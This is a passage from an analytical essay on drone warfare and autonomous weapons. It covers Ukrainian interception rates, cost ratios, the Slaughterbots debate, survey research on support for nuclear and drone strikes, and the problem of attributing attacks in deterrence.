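Ukraine's capacity to stop drones grew faster than Russia's attacks. In March, 630 drones got through, but about 2,300 would have if Ukraine had been unable to stop more than the 4,144 it stopped in December. This was largely because of interceptor drones, cheap aircraft that hunt other drones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that interceptors flew nearly 55% more missions in March than in February and had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May.

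Russia then shifted toward jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and the interceptors struggled with them. By November, jets made up about 44% of launches. Russia sent fewer drones that month than in May, but almost 80% more got through, so the kind of drone has mattered more this year than the number. According to *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026), Ukraine shot down 77% of the jets and stopped 91% of the other drones from 22 to 28 November, so 255 jets got through, compared with only about 70 other drones.

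Monthly totals could hide saturation on particular nights in particular places, but the nightly evidence also points the other way. Kohanets, in *Russia Launches Record Number of Drones at Ukraine in April*, reports from ministry figures that Ukraine stopped 92% to 95% of drones on the heaviest days of April, more than its average for the month. Decoys may explain some of this, since a big attack may contain many drones that are easy to shoot down. Drones built only to distract the defenders made up 38% of launches in December, and the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, finds that the share of real strike drones can reach 80% when Russia sends only a few. The ministry may also overstate its successes on bad nights, though the institute's count of 886 hits in December is not far from the 987 drones that the air force admitted missing.

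Ukraine attacks Russia on an even larger scale. Russia's defence ministry says it shot down more than 122,000 Ukrainian drones in the first eleven months of 2026, according to *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The daily average rose from 118 at the start of the year to more than 500 in November, and the ministry counted 1,441 in one night. These are one side's claims, and the ministry doesn't say how many drones it missed, so we can't calculate the share it shot down. Some clearly get through, as ABC News' *Russia fends off swarms of Ukrainian drones a day* (2026) notes.

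Russia's drone campaign has killed many people, but few per drone. Russian strikes killed 534 Ukrainian civilians in October 2026, according to a headline on the news site that published h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). That total covers all kinds of strikes, including glide bombs, and Russia dropped more than 1,600 of those in the last full week of November. Even if drones caused every death, and assuming Russia launched about 6,000 that month, they killed fewer than one person for every ten launched. Russia sends most of its drones at power stations, railways and factories, so this ratio is probably a poor guide to how many people a weapon that hunts people would kill.

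The comparison with *Slaughterbots* is also limited because few of the drones in this war choose their own targets, and Ukraine has more practice at stopping drones than any other country. A city that had never prepared for an attack might stop almost none of them.

### Who pays more

A defender can stop an attack but spend more than it can afford doing so. The cost-exchange ratio compares what a defender spends to stop a drone with what the attacker spent on it. At invented prices, a defender that fires a $1 million missile at a $35,000 Shahed spends about 29 times as much as the attacker. If it uses a $5,000 interceptor drone instead, it spends one-seventh as much as the attacker, as long as the interceptor hits.

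CSIS found that Ukraine had kept the ratio favourable by building up interceptors, radars and local defences, but had used up expensive Western missiles in doing so. Ukraine then relied more on jamming, which makes a drone miss instead of destroying it. CSIS recommends that Ukraine add lasers and other cheap defences.

A drone can be worth launching even if it never reaches its target, because it forces the defender to protect a wider area, use up interceptors and stay on constant alert, as CSIS's *The Geography of Coercion* explains. This is part of why CSIS calls the Shahed the most cost-effective weapon in Russia's strike arsenal, even though fewer than 10% were hitting their targets at the time of the estimate. In February 2026 Ukraine stopped 87% of drones and 64% of cruise missiles, according to the Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026). If a missile costs $1 million, the average that UNITED24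 Media takes from CSIS, Russia spent about $2.8 million for each missile that got through, ten times what it spent for each drone that did, though the missile carries a much bigger warhead.

The same outlet estimates that Russia's drones and missiles for that month cost about $465 million. At that rate, a year of attacks would cost $5.6 billion, or 2% to 3.5% of Russia's military budget by outside estimates. A large state can sustain that spending for years, but a small armed group could not pay for a week of it.

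### The film's $25 million and Russell's container

In *Slaughterbots*, the salesman offers "a $25 million order" of drones that can kill half a city and "cannot be stopped", as Fox News quotes the film. In a city of a million people, that is $50 per death, so each drone would have to cost $50 and never fail, or cost less and fail sometimes.

| Price of a drone | Drones for $25 million | Share that kill someone | Deaths |
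|---|---|---|---|
| $8, about Russell's £6 | 3.1 million | 16% | 500,000 |
| $50 | 500,000 | 100% | 500,000 |
| $500 | 50,000 | 80% | 40,000 |
| $500 | 50,000 | 10% | 5,000 |

The film's number is achievable at Russell's guessed price, even with a high failure rate. At prices available now, $25 million worth of weapons would kill between a hundredth and a twelfth as many people. The 10% in the last row is roughly the share of Shaheds that got through last spring. Using it as the kill rate assumes that every weapon that gets through kills one person. Five thousand deaths would still be more than the number on 11 September 2001.

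Russell (2022) writes that an autonomous weapon that works 80% of the time is good enough by military standards, and that an attacker worried about failure could send three. If the failures are independent, at least one of the three works 99.2% of the time. But failures caused by a defence are not independent, because a closed door or a jammed navigation signal would probably stop all three. Sending three also triples the price.

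Russell calls the image of a million weapons in one shipping container speculative. A standard 40-foot container holds about 67 cubic metres, which leaves each weapon 67 cubic centimetres, or a cube about four centimetres wide. Kallenborn notes that small drones depend on batteries and that even modest winds can spoil the pictures that small fixed-wing drones take. Weapons that small would have to be launched near their victims and would struggle in wind. A million of the $500 drones would cost half a billion dollars and would not fit into the container.

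But the number no longer looks absurd. Russia already makes more than a million drones a year, and flying many at once is getting easier. Intel flew 100 drones together in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018, Kallenborn wrote for the Modern War Institute. Russell says displays of more than 3,000 are now routine. But these shows take place over a known site in good weather, and the drones are not under fire.

### Scharre's four objections

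Scharre thought the film worked as propaganda but that "the video fails miserably" as an argument for a ban, in the words of CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) reprints the four assumptions that Scharre found in it, which range from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful":

- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones for use as weapons of mass destruction.
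- No defence works against them.
- Governments cannot keep military weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks.

Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Tegmark replied to Scharre point by point in January 2018. They argued that autonomous weapons could plausibly become scalable weapons of mass destruction, and that history contradicts his view that a ban would be useless or harmful. They called it wishful thinking to expect an unregulated arms race to make people safer. Almost nine years later, there is enough evidence to judge each of Scharre's objections separately.

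Scharre was right about the purpose of mass production. Governments now make drones by the million, but mainly as substitutes for shells and missiles, and no government is known to be stockpiling palm-sized drones for a massacre. Three years after the film, a sceptic commenting on the online essay *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* observed that nobody seemed to be developing such drones publicly, and inferred that they must be neither easy to make nor very useful. That inference is weaker now that both Russia and Ukraine are testing drones that pick their own targets. An army with hundreds of thousands of small battlefield drones could also use them against a town, even if it never planned to build a weapon of mass destruction.

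Scharre's strongest argument is that small drones can be stopped. Scharre wrote that "something as simple as chicken wire" could defeat the drones in the film, and that the American government was working on many other ways to stop small drones. Ukraine has since stopped between 80% and 92% of long-range drones in most months. Russell never denied that defences would appear, and in Popular Science's *What Might A Killerbot Arms Race Look Like?* imagines electromagnetic weapons or clouds of counter-drones. Asked whether anything would work against millions of weapons, Russell answered, "I feel like we don't want to find out." No defence has been tested against an attack of that size. Ukraine's experience does show that defences take time. The jet-powered drones arrived in June, and almost a quarter of them were still getting through in late November. A surprise attack would do most of its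 damage before defences caught up.

Governments have a poor record of keeping drones out of foreign wars. Russell points out that the Kargu-2 drones in Libya arrived during a UN arms embargo, though they more likely came from a friendly state than from theft. In September 2019, 18 drones and seven cruise missiles got past Saudi Arabia's air defences and halved its oil output, according to Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*. The Houthi movement in Yemen claimed the attack, while the United States blamed Iran. The drones probably flew to preset targets. Scharre conceded that nobody could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, and thought a ban would not change that.

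Terrorists have not shown the competence that the film gives them. Kallenborn's list of early cases includes more than 100 drone attacks by Islamic State in one month during the battle for Mosul, and an attack by 13 home-made drones on two Russian bases in Syria in January 2018. Russia said it stopped all 13, while the group that claimed the attack said it had destroyed an expensive air-defence launcher, which nobody has confirmed. In the CNAS article that ended the exchange, Scharre added an attack by three remote-controlled boats on a Saudi-flagged tanker. He predicted more attacks of this kind that would be larger and more autonomous, but none large enough to justify calling the drones weapons of mass destruction.

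That prediction has held so far for armed groups acting by themselves, partly because of software. In 2020 Kallenborn could find no commercial program for true swarms, though programs for flying many drones at once were already spreading. A group that wants to kill civilians may not need a swarm, or any drones, because a truck or a rifle is easier to get.

### Compared with nuclear and chemical weapons

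Kallenborn's 2020 study evaluates how well swarms could serve the purposes for which people have wanted weapons of mass destruction. It concludes that swarms could be highly effective at killing large numbers of people, especially soldiers in the open and civilians, who have almost no protection, but would make a poor strategic deterrent.

A drone swarm could in principle kill as many people as a small nuclear weapon. Kallenborn puts the Hiroshima death toll at about 20,000 soldiers and between 70,000 and 126,000 civilians. To kill 90,000 people, the low end of that range, with drones that each kill one person and succeed 10% of the time, an attacker would need 900,000 drones. At $500 each, they would cost $450 million, far less than a nuclear weapons programme. But that is more than 600 times as many drones as Russia claims to have shot down on its worst night, and they would have to strike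 nearly together, before people took cover.

Defences account for most of the difference between a nuclear attack and a drone attack. Kallenborn thinks that a very strong shelter and enough warning might help a little against a nuclear weapon. Against drones, defenders can use nets, guns, jammers, microwaves and other drones, and researchers at Bard College counted 537 counter-drone systems on the market. Some were unproven or worked only against certain drones, and Kallenborn calls the published analyses mixed. One model simulated an attack on an American destroyer by eight drones, half of them advanced and half off the shelf. The drones overwhelmed the ship's defences and would probably have scored four hits, but existing jamming technology cut that number considerably. The result is for one ship and can't be used to predict how a city would fare.

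Weather and defences would weaken a drone swarm in much the same way as they weaken a chemical attack. Wind, temperature and humidity often spoil chemical attacks, and soldiers can wear masks. Chemical weapons caused more than 1.3 million casualties in the First World War, about 90,000 of them fatal. Kallenborn thinks that drones are generally less sensitive to the weather than gas is. Unlike fallout and some chemical agents, drones leave nothing behind that keeps killing.

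A deterrent has to work reliably, because an enemy who doubts that an attack would succeed may ignore the threat. The share of Russian drones that got through Ukrainian defences varied between 8.5% and 19% within a year. At those rates, a state that threatened a country with 100,000 such drones could expect 8,500 to 19,000 to get through, and the country would start hanging nets and buying interceptors as soon as it heard the threat. Ukraine has not given in even though Russia has launched thousands of drones a month at it, whereas nobody would expect a country to endure nuclear strikes at that rate.

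A large swarm can be dangerous even if it makes a weak threat. Its owner gains little by announcing it and most by using it without warning, while the other side's defences are still poor. This gives a government in a crisis a reason to launch early. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, have mostly served as threats that their owners hoped never to carry out.

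## Why a selective weapon is easier to use than an indiscriminate one

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, even though the United States accepted a stalemate in Korea and a defeat in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan. Fear of retaliation can't be the whole explanation. North Vietnam had nuclear-armed backers, but the Afghan rebels could not have answered a nuclear strike with one of their own.

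Leaders have at least three other reasons to hold back: moral stigma, lasting damage, and harm to people outside the war. The table shows how each reason changes if the weapon is cheap and hits only the people its owner chooses.

| Reason to hold back | Term in the attack inequality | What selectivity does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | q and R | Little directly, though a few deaths may seem less worth a war |
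| Moral stigma | H and R | Lowers the part that comes from killing bystanders |
| Ruins and fallout | V, since the attacker may want the land | Removes it |
| Harm to neighbours, neutrals or the attacker's own people | H | Mostly removes it, if the weapon works as intended |

Political scientists call the stigma against using nuclear weapons the nuclear taboo. It attaches to the kind of weapon, so a tiny nuclear bomb dropped on an empty desert base would break it even though a conventional air raid that killed far more people would not. A selective drone escapes the taboo because people think of it as a conventional weapon, like a rifle or a shell, which has little to do with its accuracy. Attempts to make nuclear weapons more selective help show the effect of accuracy by itself.

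### The dispute over usable nuclear weapons

In 1977 the Washington Post revealed that the United States was planning to build a neutron bomb, a small nuclear warhead that releases more of its energy as radiation and less as blast than an ordinary one. NATO planners wanted it to stop Soviet tanks in West Germany. The radiation would kill crews inside their armour, while the smaller blast would spare more of the surrounding towns. Protests followed in Western Europe, and Soviet propagandists called it the perfect capitalist weapon because it killed people and left property standing. President Carter postponed production in 1978. President Reagan ordered it in 1981, but the United States never stationed the warheads in Europe.

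The bomb's defenders argued that Soviet leaders might reasonably doubt NATO would defend West Germany with ordinary nuclear weapons, because doing so would destroy much of the country. A weapon that NATO could use without ruining its own ally would make the threat easier to believe and a Soviet attack less likely. Critics argued that a president would also be more likely to use such a weapon, and that nobody knew how to stop a nuclear war after the first small explosion.

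*Discriminate Deterrence*, a January 1988 report by a US government commission on long-term strategy, extended the defenders' case to American strategy as a whole. The commission, led by Fred Iklé and Albert Wohlstetter, argued that threats of mutual annihilation were not believable in most of the conflicts the United States might face. It recommended accurate weapons, many of them conventional, that could destroy military targets and spare civilians. Some European strategists were alarmed because they thought a limited nuclear war would be confined to Europe.

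In 2009 the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press applied the argument to a losing enemy that might use nuclear weapons to force the United States to stop. They wanted an American president to be able to destroy such an enemy's weapons without committing mass murder. By their estimate, an attack on China's missile silos would kill millions of people if the warheads were large, but fewer than a thousand if they were small and accurate. Critics worry that a president who would refuse to order the first attack might order the second.

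Both sides can be right, because a selective weapon can deter more reliably and still be used more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large, indiscriminate weapon fails to deter in 10% of crises and its owner would use it in 5% of those failures, or 0.5% of all crises. A smaller, more accurate weapon makes a more believable threat and fails to deter in only 4% of crises, but its owner would use it in 80% of those failures, or 3.2% of all crises. Deterrence fails less than half as often, but the weapon is used more than six times as often. If its owner still used it in 80% of failures, the accurate weapon would have to fail to deter in fewer than 0.625% of crises to be used less often than the indiscriminate one.

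A defender could reply that if the accurate weapon kills a hundredth as many people each time, expected deaths still fall by about 94%, but this is true only if the war stops there. If even a few small strikes lead to a large exchange, those few account for nearly all the expected deaths, and the reduction disappears. The dispute therefore depends mostly on how often small strikes lead to larger ones, and nobody has data on that for nuclear weapons.

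The critics' case applies to autonomous weapons better than the defenders' case does, because drone swarms make a poor deterrent. The defenders' case still partly holds for small provocations. A government that has only drastic ways to answer a raid may not answer at all, whereas one that also has a cheap, limited response could credibly threaten to use it.

### Surveys on nuclear strikes

In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino measured how strong the nuclear taboo is among Americans. They gave people an invented news story about an al Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria, which the president could destroy with either nuclear or conventional weapons. When both had the same chance of success, about 19% preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed, just over half preferred it. The researchers concluded that the public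 has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons themselves and judges their use mainly by how militarily useful they are.

Foreign publics may judge a nuclear strike no more strictly than the attacker's own public does. An American strategy paper of 1950, quoted in Schwartz (2024), predicted that many more people in Western Europe than in the United States would doubt that a nuclear war was just. Schwartz tested a version of this prediction with surveys in the United States and India, and described the results in Lawfare. Support for a nuclear strike ranged from 37% to 54%, and was no lower when an ally or partner carried it out than when the respondents' own government did. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, so respondents didn't have to worry about nuclear retaliation.

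These findings weaken part of the claim about selective weapons. If millions of people would already accept a nuclear strike, killing bystanders causes less political backlash than the claim assumes, so a selective weapon removes less restraint.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test, an autumn 2024 survey of 2,957 American adults. Respondents read about an imaginary ground war that Iran had started and the United States was going to win. They chose between continuing the war, with a stated number of American soldiers killed, and ending it with a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. Half read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and half read 2 million.

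| American soldiers expected to die if the war goes on | Support for killing 100,000 civilians | Support for killing 2 million civilians |
|---|---|---|
| No number given | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| 40,000 | 50% | 35.9% |

The number of Iranian dead made little difference to support for a strike until expected American losses reached 8,000. Cutting civilian deaths by 95% raised support by 14 percentage points when 40,000 of the respondents' own soldiers were at stake, but hardly at all when few were. More than 20% of respondents chose a nuclear strike even to save 100 soldiers. People who held many punitive views, such as support for the death penalty, were almost five times as likely to choose a strike as people who held few or none.

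Slovic and colleagues then offered every participant both strikes and the option of continuing the war. Among people who had first seen only the strike that would kill 2 million, overall support for using nuclear weapons rose once they could also choose one that would kill 100,000. Some who had refused the larger strike accepted the smaller one as a lesser evil. When people who had first seen the smaller strike could also choose the larger, total support barely changed, going from 31.6% to 32.2%.

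This is close to what the neutron bomb's critics feared. Offering a less destructive option won over people who would otherwise have refused. But that option still killed as many people as the Hiroshima bomb may have, so the result is evidence about relative harm and provides little evidence about truly selective weapons.

All these surveys use fictitious scenarios without real political stakes, a weakness that Gelpi and Assaf (2020) point out. A president who orders a nuclear strike has to live with the consequences. But politicians pay attention to what voters would tolerate, and the surveys are probably more useful for comparing options than for predicting how many people would support a real strike.

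### Surveys on drones

Drones combine selectivity with safety for the user, so the effects of one are easily mistaken for those of the other. Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, explain that attackers used to have to trade one for the other. A pilot who flies low hits targets more accurately but is easier to shoot down. A remotely piloted drone can circle for hours while its operators check the target from thousands of miles away, and nobody on their side dies if it crashes. K, the attacker's material cost, must therefore include the soldiers an attack puts at risk, at least for a government that answers to voters.

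Walsh and Schulzke measured support for military action in two samples of Americans, a representative one of 1,000 people and an online one of 1,202. Everyone read that al Qaeda had built bases in Yemen and was planning attacks on the United States. The American response, assigned at random, was a drone strike, bombing by crewed aircraft, or a raid by paratroopers. Support was high for all three. In the representative sample, people who read about paratroopers were 28% less likely to give the attack their strongest support than people who read about drones, while support for drones and crewed aircraft was equal.

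People expected far fewer American deaths from a drone strike, but no fewer civilian deaths and no better chance of success. So drones' modest advantage came from the user's safety, and the experiment detected no contribution from selectivity. Crewed aircraft probably matched drones because the militants in the story could hardly harm those aircraft.

The effect also appears in Europe but is even smaller. Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (2025), in *Comparative public attitudes about drone strikes*, presented the Yemen story to 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany. On a scale from 1 to 7, average support was 3.77 for paratroopers and 4.00 for drones, and in Germany the difference was not statistically significant. Telling people that drones put no soldiers at risk made them expect fewer military deaths but did not significantly raise their support.

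Reminding Europeans that drone strikes have often killed civilians lowered their support by 0.27 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers typically spread), more than twice as much as drones had raised it. Warning them that the targets might not be confirmed terrorists lowered it by 0.23.

Even the small advantage of drones may be exaggerated. McDonald and Walsh (2020) argue that leaders tend to choose drones for conflicts where ground troops would be in unusual danger. An experiment that assigns the weapon at random does not account for this.

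Another finding by Walsh and Schulzke complicates the claim that selectivity lowers H. They described the same civilian deaths to two groups, but told one that the weapon was very accurate. That group felt more regret and disappointment, presumably because it expected better. So an accurate weapon kills fewer bystanders, but each death counts more against its owner. With the invented numbers used earlier, selectivity cut H from 6 to 1 and raised the highest chance of punishment an attacker could accept from 7.5% to 20%. If people blame the attacker twice as much for each bystander, H falls only to 2 and the limit rises to 17.5%. Selectivity still makes the weapon easier to use, unless the extra blame per death offsets the reduction in deaths.

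Walsh and Schulzke also varied how well a planned strike would distinguish militants from civilians, how directly the militants threatened the United States, and whether the strike was legal. Poor distinction reduced support more than a weaker threat did. A clear breach of international law also reduced support, but the effect was inconsistent when the story said only that experts disagreed about the law, and governments can usually find experts who disagree.

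Autonomy may make people less morally reluctant to attack, even if the weapon is no more accurate. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, describes the fear that leaders and soldiers will stop feeling responsible for killing when they don't understand how a machine chose its victims. Horowitz, a political scientist who had worked at the Pentagon, thinks training and clear rules on commanders' responsibility could prevent this for most weapons. In two survey experiments published the same year, he found that Americans oppose autonomous weapons less when the weapons would protect American troops, the same concern that drives support for drones.

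### Did armed drones make force more frequent?

A standard model of bargaining between states, which Walsh and Schulzke apply to drones, gives a reason to expect more war. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would suffer losses worth 20 from the fighting. War is worth 50 − 20 = 30 to each, so each will accept any deal that gives it at least 30. If drones cut one side's losses to 5, war is worth 45 to it, and it will refuse offers between 30 and 45 that it would have accepted before. Peace is still possible, but the other side now has to offer at least 45.

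In at least one American case, a more selective weapon was easier to use. In 2000, an unarmed Predator drone found a man in Afghanistan who matched Osama bin Laden's description, but no one ordered an attack. A cruise missile would have had to travel hundreds of miles, and in that time the man could have left or bystanders could have walked into the area. The CIA then sought permission to arm the Predator, so that a missile would arrive almost at once. This removed a reason for holding back, and strikes began in October 2001.

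Armed drone strikes remained rare for years. Predators fired only about 40 missiles in Afghanistan in October and November 2001, while crewed aircraft made more than 6,500 strikes. The figures for Pakistan, where the United States was not officially at war, show how this changed.

| Year | American drone strikes in Pakistan | Policy on targets |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2 | Named leaders |
| 2007 | 4 | Named leaders |
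| 2008 | 34 | Also groups of armed men who behaved like militants |
| 2009 | 53 | As in 2008 |
| 2010 | 119 | As in 2008 |
| 2011 | 73 | As in 2008 |
| 2012 | 48 | Stricter rules to protect civilians |

The weapon was much the same in 2007 and 2010, but the United States used it about thirty times as often in 2010. The government had decided that it no longer needed to know whom it was killing. One American official complained, "They count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are." Classified reviews labelled many of the dead simply as foreign fighters or other insurgents. The government used a precise weapon on people it had not clearly identified, and killed low-ranking suspects for whom it would hardly have risked a commando raid.

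Walsh and Schulzke link the later decline to the stricter rules, which the government introduced after Pakistani political parties criticised civilian deaths. But most of the decline came before the rules were introduced in early 2012, so they can't be the main cause. The criticism may have reduced the strikes before the rules did. By 2019 the strikes in Pakistan had stopped, although the United States had more and better drones than ever.

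The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British news organisation, estimated that roughly 421 strikes in Pakistan killed between 2,476 and 3,989 people, or six to nine per strike, and that 11% to 39% of the dead were civilians. In Yemen it counted 107 to 127 strikes and put the civilian share at 9% to 21%. Such wide ranges matter politically because a government that can plausibly claim the low figure suffers less political damage from an attack, whatever the true figure is.

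The availability of drones made the campaign possible but did not determine its size. Their low cost to the United States mattered most where its enemies couldn't shoot back and the host government partly agreed to the strikes. In 2004, for example, after Pakistan's ground forces failed to take an area, its government authorised a strike there and claimed to have carried it out itself.

Horowitz, Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann made a broader case in International Security in 2016 that drones have limited effects. They looked at six settings, including wars between states, crises, coercion and use by armed groups. They expected drones to matter for counterterrorism and for repression by authoritarian governments, but not much for wars between states, because the drones of the time were slow and easy to shoot down. They also thought drones could make border disputes safer by letting each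 side watch the other.

Part of that forecast has proved wrong. Russia and Ukraine now launch drones at each other by the thousand, and the vulnerability of cheap one-way drones matters less because their owners expect to lose them. But Russia invaded in 2022 with tanks, aircraft and well over 100,000 soldiers, and accepted enormous losses. Drones have changed how that war is fought, but there is little sign that they caused it.

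Alparone and colleagues, citing earlier research, report that more than half of the fifteen countries that acquired armed drones between 2008 and 2016 later used them in strikes. This does not by itself show that drones make countries use force more often, because governments already fighting insurgents have the most reason to buy them, and some would have used helicopters or artillery without them.

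### Fewer deaths per attack, more attacks

More frequent use of force could be good news if selective force replaces more destructive force. A drone strike on one house may take the place of an artillery barrage on a village. Horowitz notes that long before drones, people worried that artillery and air power were making war too easy. Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun argue that drones make small interventions easier but major wars less likely, because they help states avoid cycles of escalation.

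In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) accept the optimists' main premise, that autonomous weapons will kill no more civilians than human soldiers do, but still expect a worse outcome. Fewer deaths on the attacker's side make wars of aggression easier to justify at home, and an increase in the number of wars can outweigh the lower toll in each. If autonomous weapons halved the deaths in an average war, total deaths would still rise if wars became more than twice as common. On their argument, the danger grows as the weapons improve, so better software would not solve the problem.

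Whether selective force replaces or adds to other force depends on what the attacker would otherwise have done. In Afghanistan, where the United States was already bombing, drones mostly helped crewed aircraft find targets and sometimes struck in their place. In Pakistan's tribal areas, where a sustained campaign by American ground troops or bombers was politically impossible, most drone strikes probably added to the force used. A selective weapon can therefore reduce killing in an existing war and also spread it to places that are not at war.

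The additional attacks matter most for the claim about escalation. A strike on a country that was at peace gives it a new reason to fight, whereas an army that replaces shells with drones in an existing war gives its enemy no such reason.

### The killing of one chosen group

Russell most fears that selective weapons will be used to murder everyone of one ethnic group, religion or age. Such a use could not be excused on the grounds that the weapon replaced an indiscriminate one. A nuclear weapon is badly suited to such killing wherever groups live side by side, since it would also kill the attacker's own people and ruin their land. A selective weapon could in principle avoid both problems, but it would have to recognise its victims, which is hardest for these categories.

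Selective mass murder is already possible without autonomous weapons. In Rwanda in 1994, perpetrators killed at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi, in about a hundred days. They used machetes, clubs and guns, and checked identity cards that recorded ethnicity. Drones cost far more than machetes, but a genocide carried out with autonomous weapons would not need the very large number of participants that the one in Rwanda did.

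The need for participants may not protect people much. The historian Christopher Browning studied a German police battalion of nearly 500 men that shot about 1,500 Jews in the Polish village of Józefów in July 1942. Their commander offered to excuse anyone who did not feel up to it, but only about a dozen men stepped forward. Browning estimated that 10% to 20% of the men assigned to shoot avoided it or stopped, while the rest kept killing. Still, the strain on the shooters worried SS leaders and was one of their reasons for turning to gas.

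Participants also become witnesses who talk, desert, keep photographs and testify at trials. A massacre with few participants would leave fewer people to identify whoever ordered it, which would lower q, the chance of punishment.

Governments that murder their own citizens have often had little to fear from abroad. The UN Security Council, for example, cut its peacekeeping force in Rwanda while the killing was going on. For such governments, selective weapons would mainly make the killing faster. They would make a larger difference to attacks across borders. The killers in Rwanda and occupied Poland controlled the ground on which they killed, whereas drones can reach a group in a country the attacker does not control. That country's defences could stop many of the drones, and its government would have grounds for war, but a government that dislikes the targeted minority might do little to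 stop the drones or retaliate.

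## Attribution and the threat of punishment

An attacker can go unpunished because nobody knows who it is, or because the people who know would rather not act. The attack inequality combines these in q, the chance that someone identifies and punishes the attacker. Suppose a victim has a 90% chance of identifying an attacker and, if it succeeds, a 10% chance of striking back. Then q is 9%, and certain identification would raise it only to 10%. Tripling the chance of striking back to 30% would instead raise q to 27%. With the invented values used earlier (V at 10, K at 1, H at 1 and R at 40), an attack is worthwhile as long as q stays below 20%, so better identification alone would not deter this attacker.

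Advocates of the claim about escalation mostly stress identification. Russell called autonomous weapons "unattributable", and in *Slaughterbots* nobody finds out who sent the drones.

### What each kind of attack leaves behind

Satellites can detect the heat of a ballistic missile launch and locate the launch site within minutes. After a nuclear explosion, technicians can collect the debris and measure its mix of isotopes, which depends partly on the reactor or enrichment plant that made the fuel. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so even a vague result leaves few suspects. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, concludes that a nuclear attacker "could not expect to get away with it".

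Attribution is less certain for a nuclear bomb that arrives by ship or truck, because there is no launch to see and the laboratory work could take weeks. In 2013 Lieber and Press thought a state that gave a bomb to terrorists would be very unlikely to escape blame. They found that investigators traced about three-quarters of terrorist attacks that killed 100 people or more, and 36 of the 37 attacks that killed at least ten people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally. The more people an attack killed, the more likely investigators were to solve it. Selective attacks may kill very few people, so investigators may be less likely to solve them.

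Biological and chemical weapons can be as hard to trace as drones. Anthrax spores mailed to American politicians and journalists in 2001 killed five people, and the FBI took almost seven years to name its suspect. After the attack near Damascus in 2013, UN inspectors confirmed that sarin had been used but had no mandate to say who had used it, and Russia blamed the rebels. So the difference in traceability is mainly between drones and nuclear missiles.

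| Clue | Nuclear missile | Cheap drone |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Satellites see it within minutes | Often nobody sees it, though range limits where it could have happened |
| Materials | Isotopes point towards the plant that made the fuel | Parts that anyone can buy, though serial numbers and workmanship may help |
| Possible owners | Nine states | Many states, armed groups and individuals |
| Data on board | Destroyed in the explosion | Route and images may survive a crash |
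| Motive and secret intelligence | Supporting evidence | Often the main evidence |

Investigators can usually learn more from a drone that fails than from one that explodes as planned, so large attacks are easier to trace than small ones. If each drone has a 10% chance of coming down in good enough condition to examine, and failures are independent, the chance of leaving nothing useful is 90% for an attack with one drone and about 0.5% for an attack with 50.

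A remotely piloted drone exchanges radio signals with its pilot. Defenders can sometimes trace these signals to the pilot during the attack, intercept the video or recognise the equipment. An autonomous drone doesn't need this link, so these clues disappear, as they already do with drones that fly a preset route to fixed coordinates. Investigators may still be able to trace an autonomous drone through its engine, explosives or launch site, or through the people who bought, moved and prepared it.

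Autonomy can add evidence about who was responsible for an attack. A drone that chooses its own targets must carry software that describes them, and may carry pictures of the terrain, as the wreckage from Zaporizhzhia did. Investigators may learn who wrote the software by comparing it with software from other captured weapons. However, a more careful developer would protect the data, and a dishonest one could imitate somebody else's. Generous and colleagues also warn that an attacker could use AI to spread disinformation about who was responsible.

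Anonymity also limits what an attacker can achieve. A government that wants to force another to change its policy has to make clear who is making the threat and what they want. An anonymous killing can remove a person or spread fear, but it can't easily win a concession. This lowers V for many attacks on states, and probably explains why so many armed groups claim responsibility for their attacks.

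### A model of deterrence with several suspects

An attacker's chance of escaping blame depends on who else might have done it. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) model this mathematically in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*. They had cyberattacks in mind, but note that the same problem arises in conventional war, as when soldiers without insignia entered Ukraine in 2014 and Russia at first denied sending them.

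The model has one defender and several potential attackers, and runs in two stages. First, chance gives at most one attacker an opportunity, and that attacker decides whether to take it. Then the defender receives a signal, which represents all its evidence about what happened, such as wreckage, flight data and intercepted messages. The signal may also be "business as usual". It is noisy, so the same signal can follow an attack by one suspect, an attack by another or no attack at all. The defender then decides whom to punish, if anyone.

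Each attacker knows what a successful attack is worth to it, while the others can only estimate this. Punishment reduces the attacker's payoff by 1. The defender gains y from punishing a guilty party, perhaps through revenge or a reputation for toughness, and loses 1 − y from punishing an innocent one. It therefore punishes a suspect only if it thinks the probability of guilt is above 1 − y. If y is 0.3, the defender must be more than 70% sure.

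The defender can raise a false alarm, fail to detect a real attack, or blame the wrong attacker. Baliga and colleagues give real examples of each mistake. In 1998, for instance, American officials traced attacks on military computers to Abu Dhabi, blamed Iraq and sent a strike team, but the attackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

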